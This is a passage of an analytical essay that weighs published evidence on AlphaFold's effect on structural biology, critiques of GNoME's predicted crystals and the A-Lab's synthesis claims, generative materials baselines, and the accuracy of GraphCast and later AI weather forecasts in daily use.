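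Hill and Stein found no such increase by 2024, but their result doesn't rule one out. Their central estimate is a relative rise of 2 per cent, and the standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 22 per cent to a rise of about 34 per cent. Drug research could therefore have responded as strongly as basic research did without a clear effect appearing in the data. Companies also keep many of their tests private.

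The essay reports that the other version of the paper also covered patents. It describes no statistically significant rise between 2019 and 2025, and then a rise of 5 to 10 per cent in patents that refer to previously unsolved proteins.

Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that a structure is not enough to start a drug project. A company first wants to know what the protein does and whether blocking it would help patients, and biologists had published far less about the proteins whose structures laboratories had not solved. Between 2017 and 2020 these averaged about half a paper each, compared with nearly five for the solved ones. Hill and Stein doubt that laboratories had already solved all the proteins worth targeting, because a US National Institutes of Health programme estimated that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15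 per cent of them.

If that explanation is right, the recent growth in basic research may lead to drug projects later, though Hill and Stein call this speculative. The explanation does suggest that the missing input was knowledge about disease, which AlphaFold does not predict.

### More detail on familiar proteins

In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts poorly. For each of 530,495 proteins, they calculated "coverage", the share of the chain with a confidence score of at least 70. They then tested whether laboratories deposited more structures of well-covered proteins, relative to poorly covered ones, from AlphaFold's release through 2025. They adjusted for features such as a protein's length, how much research it had attracted before 2017 and whether it sits in a cell membrane.

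The estimates compare a fully covered protein with one that has no coverage:

| Type of deposit | Change after AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|
| All experimental structures | +41% |
| Further structures of a protein already solved | +64% |
| A shape not seen before in that protein | +41% |
| A structure with a biologically relevant ligand | +22% |
| First structure of a protein | −31% |
| First structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
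| A fold new to the whole archive | −62% |

Few proteins have no coverage, so these figures exaggerate the differences between typical proteins. Total deposits differ by 14 per cent between the top and bottom quarters, and further structures differ by 21 per cent.

Before adjustment, total deposits rose most for the proteins that AlphaFold covers worst. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, which helped most with large proteins and membrane proteins, where AlphaFold tends to do less well. That is plausible, but it means the 41 per cent figure depends on how well they separated the effect of AlphaFold from that of microscopy.

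They are also cautious about the fall in first structures. When they reran the analysis as if AlphaFold had appeared in 2016, they still found a fall, so part of the decline had begun earlier. They are more confident that first structures did not increase, and that the ones laboratories did produce were more often of proteins close to ones already solved.

Mohnen and Gans explain the pattern by arguing that AlphaFold's predictions help some experiments and partly replace others. A researcher studying how a drug changes a protein's shape can use the prediction as a starting point. But an experiment to find the first structure of an obscure protein is worth less, because AlphaFold has already predicted much of what it would show.

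This could also affect later AI systems, which need new experimental structures to learn from. A laboratory that solves a very unfamiliar protein helps whoever trains the next model but gets little reward for it. Mohnen and Gans therefore argue that funders may need to pay for such experiments. They do not predict that later models will be worse, because laboratories are also producing more of the data on ligands and alternative shapes that AlphaFold 2 lacked. Even so, narrow AI systems depend on people choosing to do the experiments that supply their data.

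### Evidence that laboratories became more adventurous

Sun, Choi and Yin came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026). They sorted the proteins in the Protein Data Bank into groups with at least 70 per cent of their sequence in common. A new structure counted as novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of new structures that were novel fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. It then stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than the earlier trend predicted.

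The change appeared among proteins with confident predictions and was largely absent among the rest. It also came from papers that cite AlphaFold, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because biologists working on unfamiliar proteins have more reason to use AlphaFold.

The estimate of 4.4 points also assumes that the long decline would have continued in a straight line, but it might have levelled off by itself. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the return to laboratories after the pandemic and the arrival of other AI models might have contributed, though neither seems likely to have affected only the proteins that AlphaFold predicts well.

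They found a similar shift in 248,191 papers that use structural information but don't necessarily produce it. The share of these papers about genes with no experimental structure had been declining, but by 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. A difference-in-differences comparison with papers that mention genes but do not use structures put the increase at 5.2 points. Research on human genes that scientists had tended to ignore also rose, by 29 per cent compared with 2020.

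### Where the studies conflict

Hill and Stein's flat total is compatible with Mohnen and Gans's 41 per cent, which comes from comparing some proteins with others in the same years. The total can stay level if laboratories switch from poorly covered proteins to well-covered ones. Mohnen and Gans's data also run almost two years longer, and their estimates grow over time.

A 2026 working paper by Jerry Qian seems to contradict both. As Hill and Stein describe it, structural biologists moved away from the proteins that AlphaFold predicts best, with average scores above 90, especially where few other scientists needed the structure. But Qian compared proteins within narrow classes, and a shift of that kind can disappear in a field-wide average. Mohnen and Gans add that Qian's decline is in crystallography, where they could not detect a change. Their own increase is clearest in cryo-electron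 microscopy, at 68 per cent.

The dispute over novelty is more serious. It arises partly because the two studies define protein families differently. Mohnen and Gans put proteins in one family if they share at least half their sequence, while Sun and colleagues require 70 per cent. A newly solved protein that shares 60 per cent of its sequence with a solved one can therefore count as novel for Sun and colleagues and as familiar for Mohnen and Gans. The studies could both be right if laboratories are filling gaps near known proteins and neglecting remote ones.

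The two studies also use different baselines. Sun and colleagues test whether novelty departed from a falling trend, so they count a slower decline as a gain. Mohnen and Gans compare levels before and after the release, which makes any continued decline a loss, even if it has slowed. Their test with a false release date suggests that a continuing decline affects their result for first structures.

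These differences probably do not explain all of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues saw the recovery among proteins with confident predictions, the same proteins for which Mohnen and Gans report fewer first structures and fewer new folds. AlphaFold's effect on the most unfamiliar proteins will remain uncertain until someone applies both baselines to the same protein groups to see how much disagreement is left.

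*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) gives a more favourable assessment. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, published the report with funding from Google DeepMind. It compares scientists whose work builds on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a 45 to 49 per cent higher rate, and the structures tended to be more novel, but the group published only 2.5 per cent more papers. Patents were 23 to 34 per cent more likely to cite work linked to AlphaFold, but the figures for other recent advances in structural biology were similar.

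These findings are associations, which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say cannot establish cause. They matched scientists on their earlier records, which helps, but ambition and money are harder to match. A 2026 working paper by Zhengyi Yu, which Hill and Stein also summarise, found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

Even if AlphaFold caused the whole 45 per cent increase, the field's total output would have grown much less. Sun and colleagues found that papers citing AlphaFold accounted for about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024. Without a 45 per cent increase in that fifth, the total would have been only about 6 per cent lower, a difference that would be easy to miss in Hill and Stein's roughly level series.

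### What the studies agree on

Qian's result suggests that predictions replace some experiments, on well-predicted proteins whose structures few people need in more detail. In other cases, laboratories use predictions to help with experiments they still consider worth doing. None of the studies shows predictions replacing experiments across the field.

The shift of ordinary biological research towards proteins without experimental structures also seems well supported. Hill and Stein found it in papers that curators had selected by hand, and Sun and colleagues found it using automated text analysis and a different comparison group. Mohnen and Gans's results mainly concern which structures laboratories solve, so they do not contradict it.

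The studies provide much less evidence that AlphaFold has sped up biology as a whole. Users and non-users publish nearly the same number of papers, and there is no clear effect on early drug research. A narrow system has changed which proteins biologists study, but nobody has yet measured whether biologists are learning about those proteins much faster.

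## Checking whether GNoME's materials are new, real and useful

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that living things already make. GNoME predicts crystals that may never have existed, so its predictions can fail in more ways. The crystal may be impossible to make, already known under a slightly different description, or of no use to anyone. Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced 2.2 million new crystals for Google DeepMind in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* and called them "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

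GNoME's materials are inorganic crystals, solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern, like table salt or the compounds inside batteries and computer chips. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of crystals that laboratories have made, has more than 200,000 entries, some of them duplicates.

### When a crystal counts as stable

Chemists start from a compound's formation energy, which is its energy minus that of the pure elements it contains, usually given in electronvolts (eV) per atom. A negative value means the elements release energy when they combine. The compound can still be unstable, because its atoms might release even more energy by rearranging into a mixture of other compounds.

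Here is an example with invented numbers. Elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −0.40 eV per atom. Someone proposes a new crystal, A<sub>3</sub>B, with a formation energy of −0.25. The four atoms in A<sub>3</sub>B could instead become two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, and the average energy of that mixture is

(2 × 0 + 2 × (−0.40)) / 4 = −0.20 eV per atom.

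The proposed crystal's formation energy is 0.05 eV lower than that of a mixture of A and AB, so the crystal counts as stable. If its formation energy were −0.15 eV, it would be 0.05 eV higher than the mixture's, and the crystal would tend to break down into A and AB.

Now suppose someone else proposes A<sub>2</sub>B, at −0.36. The atoms of A<sub>3</sub>B could become one atom of A and one unit of A<sub>2</sub>B, with an average energy of (0 + 3 × (−0.36)) / 4 = −0.27. A<sub>3</sub>B is now 0.02 eV too high and no longer counts as stable, although its own energy has not changed. A material counts as stable only relative to the competing materials that people have thought of so far.

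On a graph of energy against the proportion of B, the stable compounds are the points that would touch a string pulled tight around the underside. This lower boundary is called the convex hull. A crystal's height above the hull is the energy it would release by breaking down. The same idea works for three or more elements.

Researchers can't measure the energy of a crystal that hasn't been made, so they calculate it with density functional theory (DFT). DFT approximates the quantum mechanics of a solid by working with the overall density of its electrons instead of following each electron separately. The usual calculation makes two simplifications that matter a great deal for GNoME. It gives the energy at absolute zero, and it treats the crystal as a small block of atoms that repeats perfectly.

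### How GNoME searches

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how GNoME works in a loop. It first generates candidates, mostly by substituting elements in known crystals. Earlier searches usually replaced every atom of an element, but GNoME can also replace only some of them, which allows many more combinations. Substitution produced over a billion candidates. A second method starts from a chemical formula alone and tries 100 random arrangements of the atoms for each promising formula.

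A graph neural network then estimates each candidate's energy. Each atom is a node, connected to any atom less than 4 Å away. The network repeatedly updates each node with information from its neighbours, then converts the result into an energy for the whole crystal. GNoME uses ten such networks and treats differences among their estimates as a sign of uncertainty.

Candidates that look stable go on to a DFT calculation, which is far slower. The calculated energies become training data for the next round, and the stable crystals become starting points for further substitutions.

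The first network learned from about 69,000 crystals in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials. Its average error was 0.021 eV per atom, which fell to 0.011 eV after six rounds. The hit rate, meaning the share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable, rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent. For the route that starts from formulas, it rose from under 3 to 33 per cent. This is an impressive result for a narrow system, helped by a simulator that could keep supplying training data. But the hit rate only measures how well the network predicts DFT results, so it doesn't test whether DFT correctly predicts what happens in a furnace.

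The 2.2 million structures fell below the hull as it stood before the project, but many of them competed with one another, like A<sub>2</sub>B and A<sub>3</sub>B in the example. When Merchant and colleagues redrew the hull with all the new structures included, about 381,000 of them were on it, which brought the total with earlier finds to 421,000 stable crystals. The 381,000 figure is the better measure of what GNoME found. Future searches will probably reduce it, just as GNoME pushed at least 5,000 supposedly stable materials off the hull.

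The files DeepMind released have since grown. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026) counted 554,054 rows in the larger file in October 2026. According to *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025), that figure covers structures within 0.001 eV per atom of the hull.

### The objections of Cheetham and Seshadri

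In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri checked GNoME's predictions by hand. They went through the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in the GNoME Explorer, an online selection of the predictions, and then picked ten at random from the full list, which had 384,870 entries at the time. They looked for compounds that were credible (a laboratory could make them), novel (more than trivial extensions of known compounds) and useful, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three.

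Their main objection concerns the credibility of GNoME's predicted materials. One entry, TbSmSeO<sub>2</sub>, has terbium and samarium atoms in separate, regularly repeating positions. Both metals are lanthanides, a family of elements with very similar chemistry, and in this compound they have the same charge and almost the same radius (0.92 and 0.96 Å). So in a real crystal they would almost certainly be scattered at random over the same positions, which chemists call disorder. The disordered crystal would have the same structure as a known compound, La<sub>2</sub>SeO<sub>2</sub>, with terbium and samarium in place of lanthanum.

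A rough calculation shows why disorder is usually favoured. There are vastly more random arrangements than ordered ones, and this favours disorder more strongly as the temperature rises. If two metals share a set of positions equally, the advantage is *kT* ln 2 per metal atom, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C), that is 0.06 eV. Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO<sub>2</sub> are lanthanides, so the advantage averages 0.024 eV per atom over the whole crystal. The predicted ordered structure would have to be lower in energy by at least that much to be stable at this temperature. A DFT calculation at absolute zero leaves this advantage out, so even a tiny energy difference makes the ordered structure look stable.

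*Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) reports that in 23 GNoME entries containing chemically similar elements, scrambling the order raised the energy by a median of only 0.0001 eV per atom, compared with 0.036 eV in ten crystals known from experiments. The 23 entries had already failed a test of structural plausibility, so the problem is probably smaller in GNoME as a whole.

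Other evidence suggests that the problem is still widespread. Artificial ordering makes a crystal less symmetrical, and Cheetham and Seshadri compared the symmetry of all 384,870 predictions with that of known crystals. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they cover about 34 per cent of the list. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1 per cent of structures. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* also found that 39,067 of 45,195 GNoME structures contain at least two metals similar enough in size that they might mix.

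GNoME's own method may be partly responsible. Merchant and colleagues traced 232,477 of the 381,000 stable crystals to partial substitution, in which a new element replaces an old one in only some of its positions. Some real crystals are ordered in this way, but partial substitution also produces the arrangements that Cheetham and Seshadri doubt.

On usefulness, Cheetham and Seshadri pointed out that 18,138 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11 per cent of the list. More fundamentally, nobody had shown that any of the predicted compounds was useful, so they would call them proposed compounds and not yet materials.

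As for novelty, all ten randomly chosen entries had a close counterpart in the ICSD, usually a more symmetrical one. Cheetham later said in Nature's 2025 feature *AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?* that they had found "quite a lot of things that were ridiculous". The two chemists were kinder in their original critique, where they judged the overall compositions credible and the approach sound. They also expected the list to include some strikingly new compounds, though they had not found any.

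### How new the predictions are

Larger automated comparisons, by contrast, seem to show that most of GNoME's crystals are new. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) compared them with 14.6 million structures from 55 sources and found a structural match for only 3.3 per cent. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) found that only 3.6 per cent of 5,000 GNoME entries used a combination of elements found in the ICSD's records since 1980.

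I think most of this conflict comes from different meanings of "new". Swapping one lanthanide for another yields a new combination of elements, which counts as novel in an automated comparison but which a chemist may consider trivial. If we ignore which elements they contain, 76.8 per cent of the same 5,000 entries have the same proportions of atoms as a known compound. The comparison with 14.6 million structures also left disordered crystals out of its structural matching. Those are the known compounds that GNoME's artificially ordered ones would most resemble, so the low match rate overstates how much is new.

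### DeepMind's case for the predictions

DeepMind had already published its best answer to the objections with GNoME. Outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which Merchant and Cubuk presented as proof that the predictions "accurately reflect reality". GNoME used 2021 versions of the databases, which did not include these experiments, so the matches show that the method can find real compounds.

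The 736 compounds can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody had tried to make a representative sample of the other predictions. Chemists had also chosen to make these compounds, which were probably more conventional than the average GNoME entry, for their own reasons.

Merchant and colleagues also repeated some calculations with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84 per cent of the crystals with two or three elements remained stable. This supports the calculated energies, but the more accurate version still describes ordered crystals at absolute zero. Merchant's team lists disorder, atomic vibrations and the difficulty of making the compounds as open problems. DeepMind and its critics therefore agree about much of the science, but disagree about whether a calculated structure is a discovery while those problems are unresolved.

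### The A-Lab and its correction

On the day DeepMind announced GNoME, Nature also published a paper about the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that seemed to supply the missing experiments. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. They chose the targets from the Materials Project and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data.

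Machine-learning models trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperature for each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Software compared the X-ray pattern with the one expected from the target. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm proposed a different recipe.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They judged two thirds of them likely to be known disordered compounds that the A-Lab had mistaken for the ordered ones it was aiming at. Among the 36 that the A-Lab had classed as full successes, they found the following problems, often more than one per compound:

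| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The expected pattern fitted the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version already known | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

Five of the compounds were oxides of lead and antimony in which a third metal replaces some of the antimony. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. In three of the five, the third metal scatters X-rays almost exactly as antimony does, so the A-Lab's measurements could hardly have shown whether the two elements were ordered.

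In an *Author Correction* published in Nature in January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues say that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive, and outside reviewers checked this work. The confirmed total is now 36 compounds out of 57 targets.

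The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and it acknowledges that chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The A-Lab is still good evidence that a robotic lab can find a way to make a compound from a computer's description, without a recipe for it. Merchant and Cubuk also cited it when announcing GNoME as evidence that AI predictions had led to 41 new materials, and it no longer supports that claim.

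### MatterGen and simpler methods

GNoME generates huge numbers of variations and discards most of them. A generative model learns from known crystals to produce new ones directly, much as an image generator produces pictures. Microsoft's MatterGen, a generative model described in Nature in January 2025, can also generate materials with a chosen property, such as hardness. Tian Xie, who led the project, told Nature that this was "much more efficient than using brute force".

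Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, compared four generative models with two simple baselines. One baseline fills known crystal patterns with random elements whose charges balance. The other, ion exchange, replaces elements in stable crystals with ones that often substitute for them. From each method, Szymanski and Bartel took 500 structures that were not in the Materials Project and calculated their stability with DFT:

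| Method | Share on or below the convex hull |
|---|---|
| Ion exchange (baseline) | 9.2% |
| MatterGen | 3.0% |
| CrystaLLM | 2.4% |
| FTCP | 2.0% |
| CDVAE | 1.8% |
| Random elements in known patterns (baseline) | 1.4% |

MatterGen reached 5.4 per cent with more training data, still well below ion exchange. Only the generative models produced new crystal patterns, in up to 8.2 per cent of their structures, but none of those structures was stable. The generative approach did better when the goal was a particular property. When the target was a certain electronic band gap, which affects how a material conducts electricity and absorbs light, FTCP came close 61 per cent of the time and ion exchange 37 per cent.

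Szymanski and Bartel also added a neural network that quickly estimates energies to filter out unpromising structures before the DFT calculation. This raised the rate for ion exchange to 15.2 per cent and for FTCP to 22.4 per cent. They did not test GNoME, but these results support its design, which also combines substitution with a fast filter. AI seems more useful for judging candidate materials than for generating them.

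MatterGen's developers had one of its predicted materials, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr<sub>2</sub>O<sub>6</sub>, made in a laboratory, and the sample came out disordered. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) showed that the sample has the same structure as an oxide first reported in 1971, which contains equal amounts of the two metals and was already in MatterGen's reference data. The developers had described their sample as having twice as much chromium as tantalum, but Juelsholt's analysis of their X-ray data put the ratio at about 57 to 43, closer to the old compound than to the predicted one.

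The developers had used MatterGen to design a material that strongly resists compression. They measured its resistance at 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known compound. We can't tell from one case how often MatterGen repeats known compounds, but its developers chose this example to demonstrate that it works.

### Attempts to make predicted compounds

Nobody has yet tried to make a random sample of GNoME's crystals. In the closest test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 three-element compounds that other databases list on or near the hull. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays.

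Eight targets formed either the predicted structure or another ordered one with the same composition, but three of those eight were already in the literature. Three targets met the strictest standard, which was an ordered compound with a composition that nobody had reported. Ten more targets formed disordered versions of the predicted structure. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

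If GNoME's list had the same success rate, three in 34, it would still contain more than 30,000 new compounds. That would be a large contribution, but GNoME's rate may well be lower because about 87 per cent of its crystals contain four or five elements, which leaves more opportunities for similar elements to mix.

Success also depends heavily on which predictions chemists choose to test. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one earlier group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds by keeping to a single, well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15. In their own study, 11 targets had a low predicted chance of disorder, lay below the hull in one of the databases and were stable against small vibrations. Eight of those 11 formed, compared with none of the other 23. The researchers identified these criteria after seeing the results, so the criteria still need to be tested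 on new targets. If they prove reliable, another narrow system may help remedy GNoME's main weakness, since a small neural network estimated the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone.

Laboratories have made some GNoME crystals since the announcement. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* lists 17 recent examples recorded in the ICSD. There is less evidence that the crystals are useful. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 that might conduct lithium ions well enough for batteries, but Cheetham and Seshadri objected that the examples in the paper contain elements that usually break down too easily at a battery's voltages. None of the studies discussed here reports a working device made from a GNoME crystal.

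GNoME's calculations have had a more immediate use as training data. Merchant and colleagues used them to train a model of the forces between atoms, which can simulate how materials behave much faster than DFT.

Chemists could have tested only a small part of the list by now. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), predictions now outpace synthesis by orders of magnitude, and automated laboratories have not considerably changed the overall rate at which chemists discover and make materials.

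## Checking GraphCast's forecasts in daily use and in record extremes

Anyone can check a weather forecast within days, whereas testing even a small share of GNoME's crystals would take chemists years. Weather agencies have scored their forecasts for decades, so GraphCast had a strong baseline to beat when DeepMind released it in 2023. Agencies in Europe and the United States now issue AI forecasts every day, and the scores of those forecasts show how well such models work outside their developers' tests.

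### How a physics-based forecast works

A forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure the atmosphere but leave large gaps. To fill them, a weather agency takes its forecast from a few hours earlier and adjusts it to fit the new measurements, a process called data assimilation. The result, called an analysis, gives the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point on a three-dimensional grid around the globe.

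A supercomputer then uses the laws of physics to calculate how these values change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast. One of the simplest effects is that wind carries warm or cold air along with it:

∂T/∂t = −u × ∂T/∂x

Here *T* is temperature, *t* is time, *u* is the speed of a wind from the west and *x* is the distance eastward. Suppose the wind blows at 36 km/h and the air is 1 °C colder for every 100 km further west. The temperature at a fixed point then falls by 36 × 0.01 = 0.36 °C an hour. The full set of equations also covers pressure, sunlight, the Earth's rotation and the condensation of water. Individual clouds are too small for the grid, so the model approximates their effects with formulas that experts have refined over many years.

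The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran a forecast of this kind called HRES. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the most accurate single forecast in the world at the time. HRES had a grid spacing of 0.1 degrees, about 11 km at the equator, and took around an hour to forecast ten days.

Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so agencies also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting points. If a storm hits a city in 10 of 50 forecasts, forecasters can put the chance at roughly 20 per cent.

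### How GraphCast works

GraphCast still starts from an analysis, but it replaces the physical equations with a neural network. The network takes in the current state of the weather and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. The software then feeds that prediction back in as input, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. Each state covers about a million grid points, 28 km apart at the equator, with 227 values at each point.

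The points on a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles, so GraphCast transfers the data to a mesh of 40,962 evenly spread nodes. To build the mesh, the designers started with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and divided every triangle into four, six times over. They also kept the long connections from the coarser meshes. The network updates the nodes in rounds, as GNoME's does, and the long connections let distant weather systems affect each other within a few rounds. After 16 rounds, the network converts the result back to the grid and adds the predicted change to the current weather.

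GraphCast was trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of past weather. Weather agencies' original analyses are inconsistent over time because the agencies kept improving their software. For a reanalysis, an agency runs a single version of its system over decades of old observations. ERA5 uses the version that ECMWF ran in 2016, which includes a physics model, so GraphCast's training data depends partly on that model.

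Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on weather data from 1979 to 2017, about 57,000 atmospheric states at six-hour intervals. They trained it first on single-step forecasts and gradually extended these to 12 steps, or three days, which made its longer forecasts more accurate. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips.

### The original comparison with HRES

Lam and colleagues ran their main test on weather from 2018, which was not in the network's training data. They compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 targets, each a combination of a variable, a height and a lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3 per cent of them, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9 per cent. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

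HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, above most of the weather. With the highest level in the test excluded, GraphCast was significantly better than HRES on 96.9 per cent of targets. Its error was about 7 to 14 per cent smaller than HRES's on the measure meteorologists commonly use to follow large pressure systems.

The 1,380 targets are not independent evidence, because a model that predicts temperature well at one height will probably do so at the next. The comparison also left out rain, for which ERA5's data have known biases. But the researchers took steps to make the comparison fair, such as ensuring that neither model started with more recent observations than the other. The main claim of better average accuracy was sound, although the scoring method somewhat favoured GraphCast.

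### Why training on average error blurs a forecast

GraphCast's training minimised the mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B, with winds of 100 km/h in the town it hits and 20 km/h in the other. A forecast that the storm will hit A is either exactly right or wrong by 80 km/h in both towns, so its average squared error is (0 + 6,400) / 2 = 3,200. A forecast of 60 km/h in both towns is always wrong by 40 km/h, but its squared error is only 1,600. Training therefore favours the 60 km/h forecast, even though neither town can have winds of 60 km/h.

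GraphCast's real forecasts blur in the same way, and more so at longer lead times. To see how much this had helped its scores, Lam and colleagues also blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount gave the lowest error. GraphCast was still more accurate than HRES on 88.0 per cent of the targets, so blurring explains little of its lead. But blurring makes the forecasts less useful to someone who needs to know how bad a storm could get.

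GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model, produces an ensemble of sharp forecasts instead. Like AlphaFold 3, it uses diffusion, so each random start leads to a different forecast, which advances in 12-hour steps. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, compared 50 such forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, and found GenCast significantly better on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 targets. An ensemble they made by varying GraphCast's starting point beat ENS on only 27 per cent.

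The researchers scored these ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average |x − y| − ½ × average |x − x′|

Here *y* is what happened, and *x* and *x′* are independent forecasts from the ensemble. The first term measures the error, and the second lowers the score when the forecasts differ. If every forecast for town A is 60 km/h, the score is 40. If each forecast is 100 or 20 with equal probability, the score averages 40 − 20 = 20. Lower is better, so this measure favours forecasts of outcomes that could happen.

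A network can also be trained directly on the CRPS, as Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) show in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. Google uses their method in WeatherNext 2. At each step, the software draws 32 random numbers that slightly alter the network's behaviour across the whole globe, so each forecast stays consistent from place to place. A 15-day forecast takes just under a minute, an eighth of GenCast's time, and the ensemble is more accurate than GenCast's.

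### AI forecasts in daily use

ECMWF developed its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It began a trial of the model in October 2023 and made it an official product in February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). In July 2025 it added an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts, which runs alongside the physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). The second version of AIFS went live on 12 May 2026 and also predicts waves and snow cover. ECMWF (2026) reports that the new version's single forecast predicts both more accurately than the physics model.

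The US weather agency, NOAA, introduced three AI systems in December 2025. One of them, AIGFS, produces a single forecast. In *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain that they created it by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model, or training it further for a new purpose. TechSpot reports that a 16-day forecast takes 0.3 per cent of the computing that NOAA's physics model needs, not counting training.

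The other two NOAA systems are ensembles. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that AIGEFS consists of 31 AI forecasts and uses 9 per cent of the computing power of the older physics-based ensemble. In early tests it stayed accurate for 18 to 24 hours longer. HGEFS combines the AI and physics forecasts into a set of 62. In initial tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), the combined set consistently did better than either kind alone, probably because the two kinds of model make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

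ECMWF ran GraphCast daily as an experiment, alongside models from Huawei, Microsoft and Nvidia, until it stopped all four in an upgrade in May 2026. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) write in *Farewell to the external AI models* that these early models had shown what AI could do but were increasingly out of date. In the same upgrade, ECMWF merged HRES with one of the ensemble's forecasts, so HRES is no longer a separate product.

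Hurricanes provide the best official test of AI forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center compares every forecast with the storm's actual path and strength after each season, and in 2025 it used AI models in its daily work for the first time. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give these results for Google DeepMind's hurricane model, a relative of WeatherNext 2:

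| Ocean, 2025 season | Path of the storm | Strength of the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | Slightly better than the official forecast up to 3 days ahead | About level with the official forecast, which was better at 12 hours and 4 days |
| Eastern Pacific | Better than the official forecast and every other model from 2 to 5 days ahead | Best single model up to 2 days ahead, then behind specialised physics models |

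The official forecasters could consult Google's model, so it probably improved the forecasts it was compared with. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because Google's forecasts were not yet available. Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote Google DeepMind's research paper on the model, though measuring the distance between a predicted and an actual position leaves little room for favouritism.

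That research paper appeared in Nature in August 2026. Its main result, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), is that the model's three-day forecasts for storms from 2023 and 2024 were as accurate as other models' two-day forecasts. The model learned from records of nearly 5,000 past storms and from global weather data. Its grid points are 28 km apart, although meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required a very fine grid. The model's developers say they do not fully understand why it works so well.

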